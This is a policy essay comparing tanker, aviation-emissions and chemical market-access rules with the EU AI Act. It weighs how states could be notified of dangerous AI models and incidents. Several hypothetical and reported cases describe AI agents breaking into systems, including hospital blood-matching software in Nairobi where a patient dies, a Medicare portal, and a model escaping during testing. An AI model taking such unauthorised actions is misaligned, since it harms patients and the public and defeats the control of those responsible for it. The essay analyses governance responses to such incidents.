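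Korea would have more leverage if the provider sold a different model there. Parliament could go further than the AI Act and require any company that sells AI in Korea to report on all its most capable models, including those it keeps for itself or sells only elsewhere. The provider would then have to weigh the burden of one more report against its whole Korean business. Australia, which plans a reporting law after the Medicare break-in, could include the same requirement. But the developer's home state might still block the reports, much as the US cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

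A country where the provider sells nothing has no market access to withhold. It can prosecute the criminals if it catches them and ask the developer or the home state for a warning, though either may refuse. It can also use the reports that American state laws require developers to publish to decide which of its own systems to repair first.

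## Earlier rules that used one market in place of a treaty: tankers, aviation and chemicals

A country where a developer sells nothing has little power over that developer, but it can still benefit if a large market's rule becomes a worldwide one. This happened with oil tankers after the United States acted alone in 1990. When the EU tried something similar with airline emissions in 2012, other governments resisted, and a weaker worldwide scheme followed some years later. The EU's rules on chemicals combine a market-access rule with a duty to notify importing countries, so we can compare what each one provides.

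### Double hulls for American ports

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Section 4115, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), requires ships carrying oil in bulk in American waters to have a double hull. A double hull has a second steel skin inside the first, so a rock can tear the outer one without releasing the oil.

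Owners could not replace every ship at once, so Congress set age limits for existing ships and lowered them each year. A single-hull tanker of at least 30,000 gross tons had to leave American trade at age 28 in 1995 and at age 23 in 2000. From 2010 the Act excluded single-hull tankers of any age, though ships with a double bottom or double sides could continue until 2015. Single-hull tankers that unloaded offshore, either at a deepwater port or into smaller ships more than 60 miles from the coast, also had until 2015.

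The double-hull rule fell mainly on foreigners, since foreign-owned or foreign-registered tankers carried more than 99% of American seaborne crude imports. But the United States accounted for about 30% of the world's seaborne oil movements, and a tanker might sail for 25 years and change owners several times. A new ship with a single hull would eventually be shut out of the biggest market. It also saved its owner little, as the US National Research Council estimated that a double hull added 9 to 17% to the price of a ship and about ten cents to the cost of transporting a barrel of oil. The double-hulled share of the world fleet rose from 4% in 1990 to 10% in 1994.

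In 1991 the United States took its proposal to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. IMO members adopted double-hull rules on 6 March 1992 in *Resolution MEPC.52(32)* (1992), which amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Under the Oil Pollution Act, an owner could keep earning money from an old tanker by moving it to routes that avoided the United States, but MARPOL retired single-hull tankers from international trade at 30 years old at the latest.

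The United States never accepted those amendments. According to Marine Link, it objected that the IMO allowed an alternative called the mid-deck design and used a different retirement schedule. It kept its own law, while most other countries followed a treaty based on that law. According to Transport Canada, in 1995 Canada adopted MARPOL's rules for large tankers and the American rules for smaller tankers that MARPOL did not cover.

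### The Erika and the Prestige

The Erika, a single-hull tanker about 24 years old, broke up off Brittany in December 1999. Three months later, the European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000) proposed new EU laws, and that June France, Belgium and Germany asked the IMO to retire single-hull tankers sooner. The IMO's members agreed to a stricter timetable in April 2001, as its *Tanker safety* recounts. In February 2002, the EU wrote an accelerated timetable into its own law for tankers of at least 5,000 tons deadweight entering its ports, according to the European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2002).

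In November 2002 the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker carrying 77,000 tons of heavy fuel oil, sank off Galicia, Spain. This time the EU legislated first. The European Parliament's *Double hull or equivalent design requirements for oil tankers* (2003) describes a regulation that banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from EU ports from 21 October 2003 and sped up the phase-out of the rest. The IMO tightened its own rules that December, and the European Union (2007) credits its member states and the Commission with getting the heavy-oil ban extended worldwide.

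The EU's new port rule would not have stopped the Prestige, which was not travelling to or from an EU port when it sank. Spain was in a similar position to a country attacked with an AI model that nobody sells there. Spain, France and Portugal tried to keep such ships at least 200 miles from their coasts, but the law of the sea gives passing ships strong rights. The worldwide ban was a much firmer solution.

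In 2007 the EU also barred single-hull tankers flying its members' flags from carrying heavy oil anywhere. As the ships' home state, it was protecting people far from Europe. It declined to do the same with AI, and let European companies sell systems abroad that are banned in the EU.

### Whether old tankers moved to weaker markets

European officials worried in 2000 that ships too old for American ports would come to Europe instead, and the Prestige seems to be an example. A Coast Guard admiral told a Senate hearing in January 2003 that American law had barred the ship from carrying oil to US ports since 1 January 2000 (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tank Vessels*, 2006). International rules still let it sail, and it sank off Spain almost three years after the ban took effect. The American law protected the US from the Prestige but not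 Spain, though this doesn't show that the law sent the ship to Europe, where it might have been working anyway.

Between 1990 and 1994, the average age of tankers trading to the United States fell from 11.8 to 10.6 years, while the world fleet's average rose from 14.1 to 14.7. This also looks like displacement, with older ships moving to other routes, but the National Research Council did not attribute it to the Act. The first forced retirements came only in 1995, and many new ships had entered service in the meantime.

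Robert Cowen, an executive at the American tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group, gave the Senate committee 2002 data on voyages by very large crude carriers hired for single trips. The data show old ships moving in a less expected direction.

| Age of ship | Voyages to the US Gulf | Share of such voyages worldwide | Voyages to the EU | Voyages to Japan or South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years or older | 56 | Over 40% | 1 | 0 |
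| 21 to 25 years | 171 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The exception for offshore unloading explains most of this. The largest tankers sit too deep in the water for Gulf coast ports and have to unload offshore, so the age limits hardly affected them. Meanwhile, Japan and Korea had discouraged old ships, and European customers had avoided them since the Erika spill. The United States, which had passed the first double-hull law, had therefore become one of the less restrictive markets for the oldest and largest single-hull tankers.

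Cowen stood to gain from a stricter law, because his company had spent over $800 million on double-hull ships in three years and such a law would have removed some of its competitors. His percentages are also harder to interpret without the share of all large carriers that went to the US Gulf. Still, Japan and Korea import nearly all their oil, so the complete absence of old ships there is very unlikely to be chance. More than half of the oldest ships' voyages were to destinations Cowen did not name, which probably included poorer countries with no rule of their own.

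Stricter European rules then sent more ships across the Atlantic. In January 2003 the newspaper Lloyd's List reported that the Almudaina, a single-hull tanker due in Spain, had switched to a voyage from Gabon to Philadelphia. The ship was only ten years old and had a spotless inspection record, so the ships turned away by the Spanish ban were not always the worst ones.

In 2002 a British MP asked the government whether owners were selling EU tankers to countries outside the new rules. According to Hansard (2002), the minister replied that sales were a matter for buyer and seller, and pointed to the IMO's agreement to end the use of single-hull tankers worldwide by 2017. His answer offered little to people living near tanker routes in the meantime, but he was right that only the worldwide deadline could stop ships moving from strict markets to lax ones.

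### What the tanker rule achieved

Double hulls made tankers safer for every coast they passed. Large tanker spills worldwide fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two a year in the 2010s, though better navigation and inspections also helped.

Tanker spills in American waters began to fall before the hull rule could have had much effect. According to oil industry testimony at the Senate hearing, tankers spilled an average of 70,000 barrels a year there in the 1980s and 4,000 in the 1990s. The National Research Council attributed part of the early improvement to the Act's other provisions, especially the much larger bills owners would face after a spill.

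Other governments received no notice under the rule, but they could easily work out which ships the United States would exclude, because a tanker's age and hull type and the dates in the Act were all public. An inspector in Galicia could have known that the Prestige was too old to be allowed into Houston. Outsiders can't make a similar check on a frontier model because they can see little of its safeguards.

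A developer could copy the tanker owners by selling an older model, or one with fewer safeguards, everywhere except Europe. Stopping this would be harder than phasing out single-hull tankers. The IMO already had a treaty and a procedure that put amendments into effect automatically unless enough members objected, and AI has neither. The change to double hulls took about 20 years, roughly the working life of a ship, while developers now replace their best models within months. A tanker also has to come fairly near a coast to pollute it, so Spain could see which ships were passing.

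### Charging foreign airlines for their emissions

In the EU's emissions trading system, companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A 2008 directive extended the system to nearly every flight to or from an EU airport, starting on 1 January 2012. Airlines had to hand in allowances for the whole flight, including the parts outside Europe. In one example from the litigation that followed, only 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in EU airspace, with most of the rest over the United States, Canada and the high seas.

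The cost was small at first because airlines received most of their allowances free. If a flight emitted 250 tonnes and free allowances covered 80% of that, the airline had to buy allowances for the other 50 tonnes. At the 2012 price of about €7 a tonne, that would have cost €350, or €1.40 for each of 250 passengers. If the airline had refused to hand in any allowances, the fine of €100 a tonne would have been €25,000 for that flight. An airline that kept refusing could eventually have been banned from European airports.

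A US airline association and American, Continental and United Airlines challenged the scheme in the High Court in London, which referred the questions to the EU's Court of Justice. MLex's *Court of Justice Statement* (2011) reports that the Court upheld the directive and found no breach of other countries' sovereignty. The judgment came on 21 December 2011, eleven days before the charges began.

In *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011), case C-366/10, the European Court of Justice reasoned that the EU's emissions trading scheme applied only to operators that had chosen to fly to or from an EU airport, not to planes merely flying over Europe. Because those operators' aircraft were physically on EU territory, the EU could make meeting its environmental standards a condition of commercial activity there, even if part of the pollution began elsewhere.

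The same reasoning would probably protect the AI Act if the Seattle company challenged it, because the company chooses to sell in France and the EU may attach conditions to those sales. This reasoning would help the Commission much less with a model that escapes during a test.

### How other governments forced a suspension

Other governments still resisted after the court victory. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, and India told its airlines not to comply. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to prohibit American airlines from complying if the secretary thought this was in the public interest. President Obama signed it on 27 November 2012.

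By then the Commission had given way, proposing on 12 November to suspend the charges for flights between Europe and other countries. Its stated reason was to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, time to agree a global measure. The EU adopted the suspension in April 2013 and has renewed it several times since, though foreign airlines still had to pay for flights within Europe. The 2023 version was to last until the end of 2026 and required the Commission to review by July 2026 whether the global scheme was good enough.

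ICAO's members agreed on that scheme, called CORSIA, in October 2016. ICAO had discussed aviation emissions since the late 1990s without agreeing on a scheme, so the threat of European charges probably sped up the agreement. But CORSIA was weaker than the EU's own rule. Airlines pay for reductions elsewhere to offset growth in emissions above a baseline, but the scheme does not cap emissions, and countries could choose whether to join the first phases, from 2021 to 2026.

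An AI developer's home state could forbid what the regulating market requires, as happened to Chinese and American airlines in 2012. Anthropic nearly faced this conflict under the American export order of June 2026.

The EU has some advantages with AI that it lacked with aviation. It demanded money from airlines, which foreign governments could attack as a tax, but it mostly demands documents from AI developers. American and Chinese ministers may object less to a confidential report than to a charge on every ticket, unless the report contains something they consider a military secret. In other ways, AI is harder for the EU to regulate. A regulator can calculate a flight's emissions from the fuel it burned, but has no such formula for the danger of a model. An airline also has to land its planes in Europe, where officials can hold them until it pays, while an AI developer in Seattle can serve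 European customers from computers in Oregon.

### The clause for equivalent measures

Under Article 25a, the Commission could exclude flights arriving from a country outside the EU without anyone suspending the directive. The country had to adopt its own measures to reduce the climate impact of flights leaving for Europe, and the Commission then had to consult it about how the two systems should fit together before excluding those flights. The directive's introductory text referred to measures with an environmental effect at least equivalent to the EU's.

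If the United States had adopted a suitable charge, for example, an airline would have paid only under the American system for a flight from New York to Paris, and still only under the EU's for the return flight. The American government could have collected the money from its own departures.

No country seems to have obtained an exemption in this way before the suspension. The governments that objected most did not accept that the EU could charge for emissions outside its airspace, and adopting a measure to satisfy the EU would have come close to conceding that it could. The clause also let the Commission decide whether a measure was equivalent. It might have worked better for a government that already wanted to regulate its airlines and only needed to keep them from being charged twice.

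### Scott's account of EU market access

Joanne Scott offers an influential explanation of such rules in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014). She calls a law extraterritorial if it binds someone who has no relevant connection with the regulating state's territory, and finds that the EU rarely passes such laws. It much more often uses what she calls territorial extension. A company does something in the EU, such as landing a plane or selling a product, and EU law then requires the authorities to consider what happened outside the EU. They may look at a single shipment, the whole company or even the laws of the country of origin.

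The AI Act's rules for models fit this description well. The Seattle company's sales in France connect it to the EU, while the training, the tests and the guarded servers that the AI Office wants to know about are in the United States.

Cedric Ryngaert's *Whither Territoriality* (2014) puts more weight than Scott does on how the EU's conditions for foreign goods and services nominally rely on territory but in practice govern conduct abroad. Scott does not deny this effect, so the two accounts are compatible.

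She also claims, more controversially, that the EU is usually not trying to export its own norms. She describes its practice as "action-forcing contingent unilateralism", meaning that the EU acts alone to get other countries or an international body to act, usually toward aims that states have already agreed on, and will reduce its demands if they do. The aviation directive, for example, had an equivalence clause, and the EU suspended most of the charges once a global agreement seemed possible.

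The AI Act is a worse fit because its duties for models don't depend on what other countries do. If the United States adopted stricter reporting rules, the Seattle company would still owe the AI Office the same reports, though some people have proposed an equivalence clause for AI. The Act is closer in this respect to the Oil Pollution Act, which made no exception for ships from countries with good rules. The AI Act's aims also have less international agreement behind them than those for aviation, where almost every state had already joined a climate treaty.

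### The objection that outsiders had no vote

Critics of extraterritorial market-access rules object that they bind people who had no part in making them. In 2012, for example, the EU expected Indian airlines to pay for carbon emitted over India, although Indians do not vote in European elections. The AI Act also binds people outside the EU. The Seattle company's engineers can't vote against the politicians who wrote it, and neither can a Kenyan business that pays more for a model because of the cost of complying.

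International law does not clearly forbid market-access rules that reach conduct abroad. In the Lotus case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, so long as they do not enforce them on another state's territory without permission. The American Society of Comparative Law's *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* (2025) notes that governments all over the world now use such laws, but that the long debate about their place in the international legal order continues.

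The common reply that foreigners consent when they enter the market is reasonable for the Seattle company, which can read the Act and decide whether European sales are worth the effort of complying. It is less convincing for a Caribbean island that depends on European tourists, because the island's government could hardly have told airlines to stop flying to Europe in 2012.

A stronger reply is that weak regulation also imposes risks on foreigners who never chose them, and a market-access rule can at least represent some of those people. The tanker Prestige belonged to a company registered in Liberia and sailed under the flag of the Bahamas. Spanish fishermen had no vote in either country, but the ship's oil still reached their beaches.

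For AI, that reply works much better for Europeans than for anyone else. People in Kenya have no vote on the AI Act, and their safety hardly counts under it. Unlike the Seattle company, they might well complain that Brussels demands too little.

Regulators can answer part of the objection without giving foreigners a vote, by consulting them and letting them sue, as the American airlines did. An equivalence clause also helps, because it lets another country replace the EU's rule with one its own voters chose.

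### Safety data under REACH

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, took effect in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The company must describe the substance's properties, hazards and safe use, and larger tonnages require more tests. It may not sell the substance without providing this data. A manufacturer outside the EU can leave registration to its importers or appoint a representative in the EU, much as foreign AI developers do.

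The important difference from the AI Act is that Article 119 of REACH requires the agency to publish much of the data free online, including study results on whether a substance is toxic to people or wildlife and guidance on using it safely. Governments outside Europe can therefore read this information without having to request it. Companies can ask the agency to withhold some items if they justify the request, and it normally keeps customers' names and exact tonnages secret. Companies had registered more than 20,000 existing substances by the final deadline for them in 2018.

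The quality of the data depends on what the companies submit. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported in 2018 that about a third of the files it had checked on the highest-volume substances fell short of the requirements. Outsiders could at least see many of the gaps, which they can't do with a confidential model report.

### Notice of exports under the Rotterdam Convention

REACH does not require exporters to warn a country that a dangerous chemical is about to arrive, but the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, in force since 2004, provides for such warnings. A member that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home must notify the importing country before the first export, and again before the first export of each later year. For a separate list of especially hazardous chemicals, each member decides in advance whether to accept imports, and exporting members must make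 their companies respect that decision.

The EU implements the Convention through a 2012 regulation that goes further than the Convention in some ways. Exporters must notify even if the destination country has not joined it, and for some chemicals they generally need the destination country's explicit consent.

Suppose a French company wants to ship such a chemical to Kenya on 1 March 2027. It must tell its national authority at least 35 days earlier, by 25 January. The Kenyan authority should receive the notice at least 15 days before the shipment, by 14 February. This notice period is much shorter than the six months in the 2001 draft articles, but Kenya still learns of the shipment before it leaves France.

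| | REACH | Rotterdam Convention and the EU's export regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Companies making or importing the substance in the EU | The exporter and its government |
| When? | Before the substance goes on the EU market | Before the first export each year |
| What does Kenya get? | Published hazard data that it has to look up | A notice about a planned export, addressed to its own authority |
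| Can Kenya refuse? | It has no role | Yes, for chemicals that need its consent |
| How does it protect Kenyans? | Officials can act on the data; companies may also sell safer products abroad | Officials can stop or control the import |

Kenyan officials need the notice to learn which chemical is coming and when, and the published studies to help them decide what to do about it. With REACH alone, they would have to search through thousands of substances, some of which nobody exports to Kenya.

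Neither system stops Europe from exporting what it bans at home. In 2020 the campaign groups Public Eye and Unearthed used export notices to show that in 2018 companies had planned to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing substances banned in the EU. Journalists and voters could then debate the trade, a benefit of notification that its drafters may not have intended. The treaty also has a serious weakness, because members normally add chemicals to the hazardous list by consensus, which has let a few of them block chrysotile asbestos for almost two decades.

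The first problem with the comparison to AI is that published tests are less useful for AI models than for chemicals. Benzene is equally toxic whoever makes it, so one company's study is useful to everyone who handles benzene, including customers of a Chinese factory that has never sold to Europe. People can learn little about another developer's model from a test of OpenAI's, and the next update may make that test out of date. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company might also help criminals, whereas publishing a solvent's toxicity rarely helps them much.

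Export notification is also harder to copy for AI. A chemical shipment crosses a border with papers and a named buyer, so officials know which country to warn and customs officers can stop it. A person in Mombasa can start using an AI model within seconds of its release, and an attacker in another country can use it against Mombasa without any export to Kenya. A duty to notify would therefore have to start at the model's release and require notice to many governments at once.

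The duty in the Rotterdam Convention also falls on the exporting country. The EU can impose it on a chemical company in Lyon or an AI developer in Paris, but most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, which signed the convention in 1998 but has never ratified it.

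## Proposals to turn one regulator's information into notice for others

An exporting state notifies Kenya of a dangerous chemical because it has agreed to do so. The United States is the most important exporter of AI and has made no such agreement with Kenya. Other governments could use access to their markets to put pressure on the US government, or arrange for the EU to pass on what developers already tell it.

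### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries whose regulators enforce them. Certified countries would bar AI products from uncertified countries, along with goods made using such AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation already works a little like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards, and can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its government does not meet them.

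Under one possible set of standards, a developer would need a licence to train a model using more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It would have to tell its own government in advance how it planned to train the model, with what data and on which hardware. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and would have to report customers who were training frontier models, which the AI Act does not require of them. A regulator could therefore detect a developer that had not reported its plans.

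None of this information would go to Kenya. The home state's regulator would keep it, and the international organisation would examine the regulator instead of the models. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because international inspectors might spread the secrets of building advanced models. If the organisation did need secret information, it could copy the IAEA, which lets only a few staff who have signed non-disclosure agreements see national intelligence and allows governments to brief its director general in private.

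Kenyans would get safer models if the standards worked, but their government would learn little more than that the United States had a certificate. Adding notice would be a fairly small change. The organisation could certify a country only if its regulator sent other states a general description of each model before licensing it and a warning within a day of a serious incident. Because the proposal includes licensing, other states could comment before the regulator decided, as they could under the 2001 draft articles.

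Countries would join to protect their trade. Suppose a provider earns $60 billion a year, 40% of it from certified countries. If its home state had no certificate, the provider would lose $24 billion a year, so it would lobby hard for its government to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* also suggests making the import bans a condition of certification. Normally each country would rather let others bear the cost of punishing an outsider. Under this rule, a country that kept buying from the outsider would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests rewards as well, such as access to AI technology or computing resources for countries that take part.

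Trager and colleagues think such bans could survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its judges would weigh how important the public interest is, how far the ban serves it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. A ban meant only to enforce notice would be more vulnerable on the last point, because an importing country could instead demand a report from the developer, as the EU does.

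### If the United States refuses

The proposal assumes that the governments of leading AI countries have begun to regulate development at home. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The EU, Japan and Britain might therefore join the organisation without the United States.

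The members would then have to bar OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, along with American goods made with them. Those goods could by now include most American software. When the United States bars a small country's airlines, American travellers lose a few routes, but a hospital in Lyon that lost its American AI tools might find no comparable replacement. The threat to withhold chips would be weak too, since Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The Netherlands and Taiwan could hold back chipmaking machines and manufacturing, but few governments would start a trade war of that size to get notices about AI models.

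Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of one key state could start a cascade that makes the bans optional or collapses the whole arrangement. A key state that never joined would probably have much the same effect, because members would exempt American models, which pose most of the danger.

The threat would work better against a home state with a smaller AI industry, such as Canada or South Korea, whose developers need foreign customers more than those customers need them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* also discusses a club of aligned countries, which could start sooner and share secrets more freely, though outsiders would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate.

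The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls, is a somewhat encouraging precedent for the proposal. By 2022, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But the United States helped found it, so its record is weak evidence for a scheme that has to work without American support. Compliance also does not prove that countries have less money laundering, which is very hard to measure.

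### A sharing agreement under the AI Act

The EU and Kenya would not need American consent to share reports that the EU's AI Office already holds. Suppose that on 1 November 2027 the Seattle company discovers that one of its agents has broken into software that several Nairobi hospitals use to match blood for transfusions. The software stopped working for six hours, and a patient died. The company has signed the Code of Practice, which allows ten days to report a death, so it writes to the AI Office on 11 November.

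The Office could warn Kenya that afternoon, since the Act's confidentiality rules leave room for warnings. It could also wait a month or send no warning. It could send the agent's logs only if the EU and Kenya had a confidentiality arrangement, and none seems to be public.

A standing agreement could set a deadline for each part of the report.

| Part of the company's report | What the AI Office can do now | What the agreement would require |
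|---|---|---|
| Name of the hospital software and how to protect it | Send a warning if it chooses | A warning within 24 hours, by 12 November |
| Name of the developer and model | Disclose them if this harms no protected interest | Disclosure in the same warning, or a written reason for withholding them |
| Logs and the agent's method of entry | Withhold the confidential parts | A copy for named officials within five working days, by 18 November |
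| Later findings | Withhold the confidential parts | A copy of each update, at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident |

The file could go to the Communications Authority of Kenya. It runs the country's computer emergency team and is a regulator, which would help satisfy the Act's condition that the recipient be a "regulatory" authority. Kenyan officials could use the file to protect hospitals and investigate the break-in, but could not publish it or show it to the company's competitors. If they broke these terms, the AI Office could stop sending files and send only warnings. The agreement would also name a contact point staffed day and night, because a warning sent to a public mailbox may go unread until the next day.

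The EU would want something in return, so Kenya could promise to report incidents that its own hospitals and banks detected, including ones that developers had missed or decided not to report. These reports would be valuable to the AI Office, which learned of the RubyGems case from outsiders. The developer would have no say in the sharing, since its own duty would end when it reported to Brussels.

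A binding deadline would probably require an international agreement, which the EU's member governments would have to authorise. The Commission could set up a non-binding arrangement more quickly, but Kenya could not enforce it. Governments already sign many looser documents on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, has a criterion that a country can meet with any cooperation arrangement, memorandum or joint statement involving AI, but a joint statement would not oblige EU officials to notify Kenya.

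Even a binding agreement would speed up only the AI Office's warning to other governments, not the company's report to the AI Office. Kenya would get its warning on 12 November, eleven days after the company discovered the break-in. To hear sooner, Kenya would need a shorter deadline in the Code or a duty on the company to contact the hospitals directly. The agreement also would not have helped Australia with the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI probably did not have to report it to the AI Office.

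### An equivalence clause for AI

The EU could instead offer developers lighter duties if their home states notified all affected states. The 2008 aviation directive contained a similar offer for flights from countries with their own climate measures. In an AI version, a provider would not have to send the AI Office its early notice, model report or incident reports if its home state required the same information by law and notified those states by the same deadlines. The provider would still have to test the model, reduce its risks and protect its weights, and the Commission could still demand documents.

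South Korea would be a plausible first candidate. Its developers of very large models already report safety results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Parliament would have to require developers to give early notice and the ministry to pass information on. The ministry could publish a short description of each planned model within two weeks of learning of it, and warn affected states within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Only governments with a confidentiality agreement, including the Commission, would receive the technical file.

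A Korean developer could then deal mainly with one regulator in its own language, and the ministry would have some control over who saw the company's secrets. Kenya would receive the descriptions and warnings without having to negotiate with South Korea or the EU.

However, the clause may save developers too little money to win their support. If a developer spends $100,000 a year redacting and sending existing reports, it is unlikely to campaign for a new national law to save that amount. The clause would be much more attractive if tests approved by the home state could replace separate EU tests costing tens of millions of dollars. But Europeans would then depend on a foreign regulator's judgment. The Commission could repeat a sample of the tests and withdraw recognition if the home state sent late or misleading notices.

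The EU would also have to offer the clause to every country on the same terms. Trager and colleagues explain that trade rules allow measures to protect life and health only if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries.

The United States would probably decline. Some American officials might like to keep developers' files in Washington, but the United States would have to notify every affected state, including those it distrusts. It would also have to change its national law to meet a European test, which no government seems to have done under the aviation clause.

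### What existing bodies pass on

Kenya already belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected a renewed focus on the science of testing, and Britain became the network's coordinator.

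The network mainly shares methods. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise to develop better common tests, in which members tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026 the network issued a guide to good practice for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). An engineer in Nairobi could use such methods to test a public model in Swahili, which the developer may not have done.

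The network does not appear to routinely pass developers' confidential information between its members. Two members, the British and American institutes, worked with such information by special arrangement in 2024, when they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the developers had agreed to those tests, and membership of the network gives Kenya no right to the results. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, also says it will continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

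Security services may exchange more information than the public can see. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excluded defence and national security from its survey, partly because many of the relevant documents are unpublished and researchers cannot tell whether an arrangement is secret or does not exist. Such exchanges would be most likely between close allies.

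The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public reporting scheme for the G7's 2023 code of conduct on advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers have been able to volunteer answers to a questionnaire about how they assess risks, test models and protect them from theft. The OECD publishes the answers, so Kenya can read them all, but they mostly describe companies' general practices and contain no confidential model reports. The OECD's AI incident monitor relies on news reports, so it would have been little help with the Medicare break-in while OpenAI kept it quiet.

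The channel between the United States and China comes closer to real notification. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, when American officials raised runaway AI and the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls. Alarm over Claude Mythos revived the idea of talks in both capitals. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Later that week the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

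Most details of the US-China channel for AI incidents are still missing. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what information each side would send. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

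Two experts quoted in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, differed on what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in the US or China could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's test if the portal were American or Chinese, but not Chan's.

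Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents to it. California already requires such reports, and Illinois and New York will from January, so reports made under state law could give the US government the facts it needs to warn China.

Neither country has publicly committed to sending confidential model information through the channel. An alert might include a few secret facts about an attack, but the United States is unlikely to give its main rival a developer's test results. Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not give either side prior notice of a particular model.

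Other states are not part of the channel. If an American AI agent disabled hospitals in Shanghai and Nairobi, China might get an alert within hours while Kenya got nothing. George Chen, a consultant quoted by ABC News, thought the mechanism could set a precedent for other countries.

### Leaks, candour and retaliation

If each recipient of a file independently had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 9% with nine recipients (the AI Office and the network's eight members outside the EU) and about 85% with 190. The real chances would vary from country to country, but the risk would still grow with each recipient, which is a good reason to keep detailed files within a small group. A warning to disconnect some hospital software could go to many more governments, because it is useful mainly if it reaches people quickly.

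Even a short warning can tell criminals which software has a flaw. The AI Office could give the software's maker a day or two to prepare a fix before warning others, unless attackers were already using the flaw. In the Nairobi example, someone has already died, so the hospitals should hear at once.

A sharing agreement could help keep developers' reports candid by forbidding recipients to use a report to fine or sue the company that wrote it, although Kenyan police could still gather their own evidence. But the Commission cannot fine a company for withholding information the law does not require, and much of what OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials in 2026 may have been voluntary. The Office could promise not to forward voluntary briefings unless people were in immediate danger. Affected states would then miss some useful information, but the Office would probably keep hearing about incidents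 that companies did not have to report.

The system is harder to protect against a hostile home state. If the AI Office sent technical details of an American hacking model to a government that the United States distrusted, the United States could restrict what its developers sent to the AI Office, which would leave both the EU and Kenya worse off than before. A sharing agreement could give the home state 48 hours to object before the technical file went abroad, much as intelligence services often let one another object before passing on their material. The United States could then block some files, perhaps for bad reasons, but it should have no power to delay the first warning.

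American officials would have a weak case for punishing the EU over such a warning. A note advising Nairobi's hospitals to disconnect their blood-matching software would not reveal how the Seattle company had trained its model. The United States has also proposed exchanging incident alerts with China, so it could hardly object in principle to the EU sending one to Kenya.
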